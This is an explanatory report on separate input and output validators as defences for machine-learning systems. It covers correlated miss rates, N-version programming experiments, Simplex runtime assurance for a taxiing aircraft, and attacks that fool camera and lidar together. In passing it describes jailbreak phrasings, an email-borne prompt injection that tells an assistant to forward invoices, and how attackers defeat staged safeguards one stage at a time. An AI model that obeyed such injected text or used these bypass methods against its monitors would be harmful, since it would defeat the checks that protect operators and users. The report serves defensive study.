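# Independent input and output validation as a defence for machine learning systems against manipulation

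## What separate validators are and when adding them helps

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An image classifier learns from labelled pictures, and a chat assistant learns from a very large body of text. An attacker can make the system produce results its operator never wanted by tampering with the examples or by finding an input that exploits something it happened to learn. Training models to resist such attacks has helped only to a limited extent. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) concluded that the language models of the time remained highly vulnerable to malicious prompts despite a growing number of proposed defences.

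Another defence is to add validators around a model without changing the model itself. A validator is a separate component that inspects an input, an output or training data and can block it. The learned system whose inputs and outputs the validators check is called the guarded model. Some validators are a few lines of rules, and others are learned systems. A validator that is a language model trained to classify text as allowed or not is called a guard model. A validator can miss a harmful case by letting it through, or raise a false alarm by blocking a harmless one.

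Separate validators are now common practice. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's language models to other businesses, runs both the user's prompt and the model's completion through an ensemble of classifiers. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers are combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that if any one fails, it does less damage. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on different cases, which is harder to establish than how many safeguards there are.

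### The attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered stop signs that vision models misclassified as speed limit signs. Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker plants training examples that make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. In one version, the planted pictures all contain a small square of white pixels and have a label the attacker chose, and the trained model then gives that label to any picture containing the square.

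The other two attacks concern language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards forbid. Microsoft's *Content filtering* includes examples in which the user tells the assistant to become a different chatbot without limitations, or asks to talk only in URL encoding, the notation that web addresses use for special characters. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads as data, and the model follows them. For example, an email might contain a line that tells the recipient's assistant to forward certain messages to an outside address. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" more broadly. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, which affects where a check must be placed.

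Any of these attacks becomes more dangerous when the attacker is adaptive, meaning that they know the defence and search for inputs that defeat it. A spammer, for example, might run each draft through a copy of the spam filter until one gets through. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) noted that attackers who knew how a defence worked had repeatedly defeated defences with high scores on robustness benchmarks.

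### Three places to stand

A validator on the training data runs before the guarded model is trained. It removes examples that look planted, or that would teach the model something its developer does not want it to know. An attacker's prompts cannot extract knowledge the model never learned, but the validator cannot respond to attacks it was not designed for. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that removing toxic or sensitive material can leave a model worse at generalising and at recognising harmful content.

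The other two positions are in the path of live traffic. Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant to summarise a supplier's latest email, which contains a hidden instruction to forward the month's invoices to a stranger.

1. The input check receives the employee's sentence, computes a score for how likely it is to be an attack, and compares the score with a threshold. The sentence is harmless and passes.
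2. The guarded model fetches the email, reads it together with the request, and produces two things: a summary and a command to forward the invoices.
3. The output check inspects both. One of its rules allows mail to go only to addresses that the employee has named, so it blocks the command and lets the summary through.

The input check could not have caught this attack, because the email arrived after the check had finished. An output check examines the result whatever route the attack took, but it may fail to recognise a harmful result. For example, an answer in URL encoding can pass a check that looks for forbidden words in plain English. Some designs add a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations instead of its text.

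A validator may also give no verdict, for example because its server is down or the text is too long for it. It fails open if the assistant sends the reply anyway, and fails closed if the assistant withholds it. The older literature on computer security favours failing closed. One of the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, is to base access on permission, so that anything not expressly allowed is forbidden. Failing open makes an attack easier, since crashing a validator may take less skill than deceiving it, but failing closed means that the service goes down whenever the validator does.

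### Two ideas from computer security

Defence in depth means placing several barriers in an attacker's way, on the assumption that each has flaws. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces a popular picture of it, a row of Swiss cheese slices in which something gets through only where the holes line up. Evtimov and colleagues tie the practice to the principle of work factor, which also goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder. Perfect security is usually unattainable, so the defender tries to make an attack more work than it is worth.

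The reference monitor comes from a stricter way of thinking. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share, and it commissioned a panel to work out how. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote up the result. At its centre is a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

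- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism, since otherwise its verdicts mean nothing.
- The system always invokes it; any program that may skip it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same requirements.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing, because without that there is no ground for believing that it works in every case.

Anderson tested a commercial system, the Honeywell HIS 635, against these three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for input and output the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the system did not always invoke the mechanism. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.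 NIST keeps the three requirements in its catalogue of security controls, in nearly the same words, as CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows.

Validators around a learned model meet these requirements unevenly. The office assistant read an email that had not gone through the input check, which broke the requirement that the mechanism always be invoked. A guard model is hard to make tamper-proof because it has to read the attacker's text, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that such detectors can themselves be attacked. Nobody can verify a guard model with billions of parameters in Anderson's sense. Simple rules come closer, and *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests using if-then rules and decision trees outside the model to limit the effects of a model failure. It adds that an operator cannot rely on a model to detect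 a rise in its own error rate.

Anderson would probably have distrusted this arrangement. The panel criticised vendors of its time for adding security to finished systems, and it gave such retrofits little chance of working. A filter around a trained language model is a retrofit. Still, nobody yet knows how to build security into the model, and a designer who expects the model to misbehave can at least restrict what it is able to do. Much of the system's security then depends on the validators, most of which are not small, verified mechanisms. The remaining hope is that several imperfect validators will make up for each other's failures.

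### The arithmetic of two validators

Take two validators, A and B, with miss rates p₁ and p₂, and let a case through only if both pass it. The joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that get past both, is

p₁·p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

Here φ is the miss correlation. It is 0 if the misses are independent, positive if A and B tend to miss the same cases, and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. The formula is an identity, so it holds however the validators work. If 1 stands for a miss and 0 for a catch, the chance that both validators miss is the product of the two averages plus the covariance, which is φ times the product of the two standard deviations. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use the formula to point out that multiplying the miss rates, the usual argument for stacking safeguards, is the special case φ = 0.

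If two validators each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss the same attack 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. If their misses are correlated with φ = 0.4, the joint miss rate rises by 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 3.6 percentage points, to 4.6%.

| φ | Harmful cases that pass both | Share of A's misses that B stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
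| 0.7 | 7.3% | 27% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

B still helps at φ = 0.4, since it stops more than half of what A lets through. As Alotaibi and Ahmed put it, correlation shrinks the gain without removing it. Correlation matters more as the validators get better, which the table does not show. If each validator misses 1%, the joint miss rate is 0.01% when they are independent but about 0.41% at φ = 0.4, some forty times as much. When two validators have the same small miss rate, the product term is negligible and the joint miss rate is roughly φ times that rate. At φ = 0.4, a second validator of equal quality therefore cannot cut the misses by more than a factor of 2.5, however good both of them are.

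φ can reach 1 only if the two validators have equal miss rates. If one misses 10% and the other misses 1%, φ cannot be above about 0.30, even if every miss of the better validator is also a miss of the worse. A low φ between unequal validators is therefore weak evidence of independence. The formula also requires both validators to judge the same inputs side by side, but in a real chain an early component may rewrite the prompt before a later one sees it. With three or more validators, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the joint miss rate. One summary for larger panels is the effective number of judges, which this report covers in its discussion of model judges that approve an agent's actions.

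False alarms add up when either validator can block a request, because a harmless request has to pass both. Two checks that each block 1% of harmless traffic will together block about 2% (1.99% if their false alarms are independent, less if they overlap). Suppose a service handles a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and A alone misses 10 of those. Adding B reduces the misses to 1 if the two validators' misses are independent, and to between 4 and 5 if φ is 0.4. In both cases B blocks about 9,900 more harmless requests, but in the second it catches about 40% fewer additional harmful ones. An operator could instead block only the requests that both validators flag, which would reduce false alarms but let through every harmful request that either validator misses.

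Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, do the same calculation for a whole chain, using illustrative detection rates rather than measured ones. A guarded model that refuses 60% of malicious prompts lets 40% through. An input check that stops 70% of those and an output check that stops half of the remainder reduce that to 6%, while the two checks together block 4.9% of legitimate requests. The same chain does much worse against instructions hidden in a retrieved document. The model alone lets 80% through, the input check lowers that only to 76%, and the output check lowers it to 42%. These figures still assume independence, so the poor result comes from the input check being unable to see the document.

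### Random faults and chosen inputs

A joint miss rate is an average over a fixed set of cases. It matches what the operator will see in practice if harmful cases arise without regard to what the validators are good at, as typing errors and worn parts do. An attacker, however, looks for inputs that the validators miss. If the joint miss rate is 1% on 10,000 harmful prompts, 100 of them pass both checks, and the attacker needs only one, which will often work a second time. The defence should therefore be judged by whether an attacker can find an input that passes every check, and how difficult that is.

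Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 63%. At 4.6% per attempt, it is 99%. A real attacker also learns from each refusal. Help Net Security reports tests in which an adversary who could try repeatedly broke through about half of the protections.

Feedback weakens the multiplication argument even more. If each of two checks would pass one random variation in a thousand, an attacker who guesses blindly and learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs around a million tries. If the system reveals which check blocked the attempt, the attacker can vary the prompt until it passes the input check, keep the part that worked, and then do the same for the output check. As long as the two parts do not interfere, this takes around two thousand tries, because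 the tries needed for each check are added rather than multiplied. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 attack of this kind, in which McKenzie and colleagues defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence.

In 1972, Anderson traced this to designers who had assumed a benign environment and built controls to contain accidents. Anderson was also sceptical of testing systems with "tiger teams" that tried to break into them, because a successful attempt reveals a flaw but a failed one leaves the state of the system unknown. A low joint miss rate on past attacks calls for about the same caution, since it doesn't show how well the validators would catch new ones.

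Extra validators can still help against an attacker, because their demands can conflict. A filter that rejects improbable strings of characters forces the attacker to write fluent prose, and fluency does not help get past a classifier that judges meaning. Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt even when they knew every component. They recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. The validators' separate miss rates do not show how long an attacker's search will take. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that an attacker may do better or worse against the combined safeguards than tests of each one alone would predict.

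### What validators can share

The size of φ, and how easily one input can defeat everything at once, depend on what the validators share with each other and with the guarded model. Vassilev and colleagues caution that detectors built on language models "may have correlated failures" with the models they monitor. The standard advice is to keep validators and models separate. The NCSC recommends different architectures and different subsets of the training data, and SE-ML's *Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs*, an entry in a catalogue of practices for machine learning engineers, rules out shared code, weights and runtime dependencies between a model and its verifier. This advice is sensible but comes with no measurements. Alotaibi and Ahmed complain that writers on the security of language models infer that two mechanisms are independent because they look different, without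 estimating how independent they are.

Six things can be shared, and a pair of validators may well share several of them:

- Specification: validators that implement the same written policy will all pass whatever the policy forgot to forbid.
- Training data: if the examples contain no Telugu in Latin script, to take a case from Darapaneni and colleagues, neither the input check nor the output check will recognise an attack written in it.
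- Base model: an attack that somebody develops on one descendant of a publicly known model tends, as the NCSC warns, to work on its other descendants too.
- View of the input: validators that all read the user's message and never the retrieved document are blind to the same attack, however differently they are built.
- Hard inputs: some cases are difficult for any detector, so misses can coincide even where nobody shared anything, which is the starting point of the difficulty model that researchers devised for independently written programs.
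- Infrastructure: when validators run on the same servers or load the same library, one outage or one corrupted update can disable them all, and the guarded model's operator may find out only afterwards whether they failed open or closed.

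## Twenty-seven programs written from one specification

Engineers who wrote software for aircraft and railways asked whether separately built components fail on different inputs long before anyone put filters around language models. Their technique, N-version programming, dates from the late 1970s. Several programmers or teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, every version runs on every input, and a voter takes the majority answer. The same arithmetic applies to validators, with a version that gives a wrong answer corresponding to a validator that misses a harmful case.

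By the mid-1980s the technique was in service. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two programs on separate processors, and the system disconnected itself when their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two programs around Gothenburg and switched the signals to red if their outputs differed. Some advocates expected voting to make careful development unnecessary, and one suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. All of this assumed that programmers who work independently produce programs that fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

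### The experiment

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads a set of points that represent radar echoes, checks them against fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and determines whether to launch an interceptor. One condition, for example, tests whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered their questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. Knight and Leveson had also rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities found in an earlier experiment.

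Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set would have removed mistakes that several versions had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program, counting any discrepancy as a failure. Since each input represented an unusual radar event, they estimated that a million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of operation.

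Six of the 27 programs never failed, 23 (including those six) were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate to calculate the probability that two or more of 27 independent versions would fail on the same input. If the versions were independent, about 127 joint failures would be expected in a million inputs. The observed number was ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

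Some pairs failed together much more often than you would expect from the total. One Irvine version failed on 936 inputs, including all 323 on which one Virginia version failed. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on 0.3 inputs on average. The miss correlation φ for this pair is about 0.59, the highest value possible given their failure rates. Other pairs never failed on the same input.

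### Shared mistakes

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults in the programs, about half of which appeared in two or more programs. The unshared faults were often ordinary slips, such as looking up the wrong element of an array, while the shared ones tended to come from a poor grasp of geometry or computer arithmetic. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by taking one point as the vertex and measuring the angle between the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot to check for 180. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

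A shared mistake did not always produce joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. This fault made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, faults in different parts of two programs sometimes caused failures on the same inputs. Inspecting two components for common flaws is therefore not enough to tell whether they will fail together, and testers have to run both on the same cases and count the joint failures.

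### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than proper N-version programming, that 200 acceptance test cases were far too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA study with six programming languages, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, only one pair of which was identical.

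In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that a voter compares outputs, not faults, and that the UCLA group had not published the failure data needed to test independence. They also thought the UCLA programs had less chance to differ, because the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, while their own was six pages long and left the choice of algorithm to the programmer.

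The best evidence in the dispute came from NASA and was reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A group that included Kelly tested twenty programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one UCLA recommended, and also rejected independence. The objection that students are not professionals is harder to dismiss, because all of these experiments used students. Knight and Leveson could answer it only with an anecdote about one participant with more than ten years of professional experience, whose program had failures that correlated with those of a program by a student who had none.

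### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never meet can still fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a version fails on input x, if somebody draws the version at random from all those that programmers might write to the specification. Draw two versions separately. On any given x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

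P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what we would expect if the versions failed independently. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so on average, separately developed versions fail together more often than independence would imply, even without copying.

Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.5. A single version fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9%, of inputs. Two versions fail together on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, of inputs, nearly all of them hard. This is about seven times the rate if failures were independent, which would be 0.059², or 0.35%. In the earlier formula for joint misses, φ is about 0.39. A third version would only halve the joint failures, to 1.25%, because it too fails on half of the hard inputs.

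Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, getting below that rate would take seventeen programs. If more than half of the population fails on some input, adding voters makes the vote more likely to be wrong on that input. Validators that can each block a case avoid this last problem, because adding one never causes more misses.

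The model describes an average over all the pairs that might have been written, and a particular pair may do better or worse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual because the variance is difficult to estimate. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems require.

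### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Suppose that the two versions come from two different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The joint failure rate becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. If the hard 10% of inputs for A and the hard 10% for B in the example above don't overlap, each version still fails on 5.9% of inputs, but both fail on only 0.11%, a third of the rate expected if their failures were independent.

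Having different authors is therefore not enough, and using different methods helps only if they tend to fail on different inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) calls such arrangements design diversity. Managers can trust separate teams to make different choices, or they can force them to, for example by prescribing different programming languages. However, according to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 partly because separating the teams would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers, which catch mistakes in the requirements.

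Versions can still be worth combining when their failures are correlated. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, credit this argument to Hatton, and results from the 1986 programs support it. A single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three failed on about 40. The vote would have failed on only about one if the versions had failed independently, so a designer who had promised a regulator that rate would have understated failures by a factor of about forty.

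In 2004, Littlewood and Strigini applied this reasoning to security, where an attacker chooses the inputs. In the example, an attacker who recognises the hard inputs and sends only those gets past both versions 25% of the time instead of 2.5%. Diversity has nevertheless helped detect malicious software. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes a system by Oberheide and colleagues that checked suspicious files with several antivirus engines in parallel. It caught 98% of a fixed collection of 7,220 malware samples and did better than a single engine in 35% of cases.

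### Programs written by language models

N-version programming stayed rare partly because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with the technique again.

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools for writing and running programs. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems and asked each for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases and were then tested on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven of those 48 versions never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

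Changing the programming language made almost no difference to the joint failures. Two or more of the Python programs failed together on 419 inputs, and the number was the same for the Rust programs and for the Pascal programs. There were only 429 such inputs in total, so most of them must be common to all three languages. Pairs of programs from different agent systems also often failed on exactly the same inputs.

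The main cause was how programs calculated the smallest circle that encloses three points, which two of the conditions require. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, that circle has the longest side as its diameter and is smaller than the circle that passes through all three points. Many programs calculated the larger circle. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like a geometry mistake that many models make.

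They also simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. They regard this as strong evidence that the technique is useful with coding agents. But much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures made up 56% of all single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173, and voting would have reduced failures by correspondingly less.

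A larger study suggests that the problem extends beyond missile geometry. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems in five languages, using three prompting methods. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the gain it would have produced if failures were independent, and voting among five achieved 44%. With five programs, the share of problems solved correctly rose from 88% to 91%.

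When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the gain was less than 30% of what it would have been if the programs failed independently. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt. The calculation assumes that all tests for a problem are equally hard, so part of the shortfall arises because some tests are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee would predict, and not because of anything the models share. But differences in test difficulty alone do not readily explain why groups that mixed models did better than groups from one model.

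*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that use one family of models to write software, defend it and test it for weaknesses. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder introduces a flaw in situation x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. The share of situations in which a flaw gets through is E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t), which is Littlewood and Miller's formula with a checker in place of the second program. Ghanem argues that a common origin raises the covariance, because a model is unlikely to flag the kind of code it tends to write.

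Buying the checker from another company may not help much. Two companies can be separate in organisation and finances and still license the same model, and even rival models are trained on much of the same public code. Conventional code analysers and formal proofs do not share a model's blind spots, but they help only with the kinds of flaw they cover. Ghanem proposes testing for independence directly by dividing the rate at which the checker misses the builder's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from other sources. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates shared blind spots. So far researchers have measured related effects only in pairs of generated programs and in models that judge other models, and Ghanem labels the claim about all three roles a hypothesis.

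## Simple supervisors and second sensors in aircraft and cars

In N-version programming, the second program does the same job as the first, so it tends to fail on the same hard inputs. Lui Sha proposed giving the second program an easier job, and illustrated the idea with sorting in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". A fast, unverified sorting program runs first. Checking whether its output is in order takes one pass through the list, and if the check fails, a slow program proved correct sorts the list instead. As long as the fast program can only rearrange the items, the list comes out sorted despite any mistakes in that program.

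Sha called the general scheme the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

### How the Simplex architecture works

An unsorted list does no harm before it is checked, but detecting that a vehicle has left the road is too late to prevent a crash. Checks on moving machines must therefore predict unsafe movements.

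1. A high-performance controller, which nobody has verified, proposes a command.
2. A simple controller stands by. Engineers have proved that it can bring the machine to safety from any state within a certain set, called the recoverable region.
3. A monitor measures the machine's current state and calculates where the proposed command would take it by the next step.
4. If the machine would still be in the recoverable region, the command goes through. Otherwise the monitor hands control to the simple controller while recovery is still possible.

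The machine starts in the recoverable region, and every step either keeps it there or switches it to a controller that can recover from there. This argument does not depend on how the high-performance controller works, so it holds even if that controller is a neural network that an attacker has taken over.

Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 25 knots, pointing 5 degrees away from the direction of the runway, and the simple controller only brakes, at 2 metres per second squared. The aircraft needs about 41 metres to stop and drifts 3.6 metres sideways while stopping. The monitor must therefore trigger the brakes while the wheels are still at least 3.6 metres from the runway's edge, plus whatever distance the aircraft covers in one step. At half the speed, the drift is only 0.9 metres.

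This monitor is independent of the network in a different sense from a second program or classifier. It learns nothing from data, so it cannot have learned the same gaps from the same examples. It also checks whether there is enough distance to stop, rather than whether the network's answer looks right. A low sun may cause errors in a network that reads camera images, but it doesn't affect whether 3.6 metres is enough to stop in. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the inputs that are hard for the network need not be hard for the monitor. Such a monitor can also be small enough to analyse completely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

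In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo summarizes the paper's conclusion that a simple and reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity. Part of the reason is that development effort is limited. Sha assumed that a program's failure rate rises in proportion to its complexity and falls in proportion to the effort spent on it. For example, a program of complexity 1 built with 10 units of effort might have a failure rate of 0.1 per mission, and would then complete 90.5% of missions without failure. Three versions that split the same effort equally would each complete 74%, and a majority vote among them would succeed in 83%, even if their failures were independent. A core one tenth as complex, built with half of the effort, would work in 98% of missions.

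Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) considers it the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until properties of neural networks can be proved directly. One of the paper's examples, Auto GCAS, involves no machine learning. It takes over when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, and the complex controller it overrides is the human pilot.

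### A network that steers a taxiing aircraft

Boeing's TaxiNet is a neural network that helps keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. The network estimates the aircraft's position from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, and a handwritten controller turns the estimate into a steering angle. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

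The avionics company Collins Aerospace built a runtime assurance system around the network, with funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Ordinary certification does not work here because the standard for airborne software requires evidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else, and nobody can trace a network's code back to requirements (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*). The Collins design instead limits the consequences if the network behaves unexpectedly.

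Three monitors estimate the cross-track error, which is the distance between the centreline and the aircraft's own axis.

| Monitor | Source of its estimate | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Velocity from satellite signals, summed over time | By default |
| Computer vision | Conventional edge and pattern detection that finds the painted line | When GPS is unavailable or has the larger error |
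| Inertial | Measured accelerations, summed over time | When neither of the others is available |

A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A second component predicts where the aircraft would come to rest and issues a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. Collins generated the selector and the command logic from formal specifications, together with proofs that they are correct. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, and the system uses it only to decide when to lift a SLOW or HALT command.

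To mislead the network, the team deliberately trained it on images from only part of the day. One version trained only on morning images had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another trained only on afternoon images had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study by General Electric researchers for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) report test errors for similar networks trained on simulated runway images. The squared error of a network trained on morning images was about twice its usual level in the afternoon and about 45 times that level at night.

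The assurance tools also ran on a small test aircraft. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes how they detected noise or an obstruction in the camera feed and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. In another test, they detected an obstacle and steered around it. Neither Cofer nor DARPA reports the number of runs, how often the monitors failed to intervene, or how often they stopped an aircraft that was in no danger. The results show that the design can work, but not how reliable it is.

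These tests did not include an attacker. In principle, a monitor that tracks the aircraft's position should still work against one, because it can detect that the aircraft is heading for the grass whether poor training or a deceptive mark on the runway caused the error. This holds only if the attacker cannot also manipulate the monitor. An attacker who only wants to block a runway may need only to trigger the HALT command.

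### The monitor's own measurements

The proofs of the switching logic hold only if its measurements are accurate to within a known error. If the position in the taxiing example may be wrong by a metre, the monitor has to brake at 4.6 metres from the edge instead of 3.6. If the error has no known limit, no margin can be proved safe.

Errors build up quickly when a position is estimated by adding up small measurements. A constant velocity error of 5 centimetres per second shifts the GPS estimate by 1.5 metres in 30 seconds, which is Boeing's entire allowance. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared shifts the inertial estimate by 4.5 metres in the same time. The Collins system limits this drift by resetting the GPS position from the vision estimate and starting the inertial monitor from the better of the other two estimates. But an error in the vision estimate can then spread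 to the other monitors, even though they rely on different physics.

The vision monitor, like the network, depends on the painted line. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), which analyses the same taxiing task, lists invisible or obscured markings as one cause of an aircraft leaving the runway. Missing paint might at least lower the monitor's confidence. A false line could be worse, since it might mislead both the network and the monitor in the same direction. Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network they supervise.

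A GPS receiver can check its measurements for contradictions by using more satellites than it needs and testing whether all the signals fit a single position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts this method to landing by camera. A network locates features of the runway in the image and estimates the uncertainty of each, and a monitor flags any set of features that does not fit the runway's known shape. This should catch a misplaced corner, but not an error that shifted all the features consistently. The uncertainties also come from a trained network.

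### Camera and lidar as checks on each other

A monitor in a car has no painted line or known runway shape to compare its measurements with, because nobody can map every obstacle in advance. Developers rely on a second sensor instead. Many automated cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. One network detects obstacles in the camera images, and another detects them in the lidar's point cloud. Engineers expected this to protect against attacks as well as accidents, because they assumed that an attacker could not deceive both sensors at once. Known attacks supported that assumption. Stickers on an object change its colours but not its shape, so they barely affect lidar, and researchers who had fooled a lidar with lasers had not shown that lasers would also fool the camera's network.

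Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested the assumption with a single object with an altered shape. Shape affects both the camera image and the LiDAR point cloud. They attacked networks from Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems. With full knowledge of the networks, they used a computer search to find altered versions of ordinary objects such as a traffic cone. They counted an attack as successful only if both the camera network and the LiDAR network missed the object, because then no rule for combining the two outputs could detect it.

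| Test | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recorded street scenes, four pairs of networks | Detected in every scene | Both networks missed it in 91–100% of scenes |
| Full-size cube on a road, real lidar only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Miniature road, real camera and lidar | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Both networks missed it at 18 of 20 positions |
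| Simulated Apollo car | No collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

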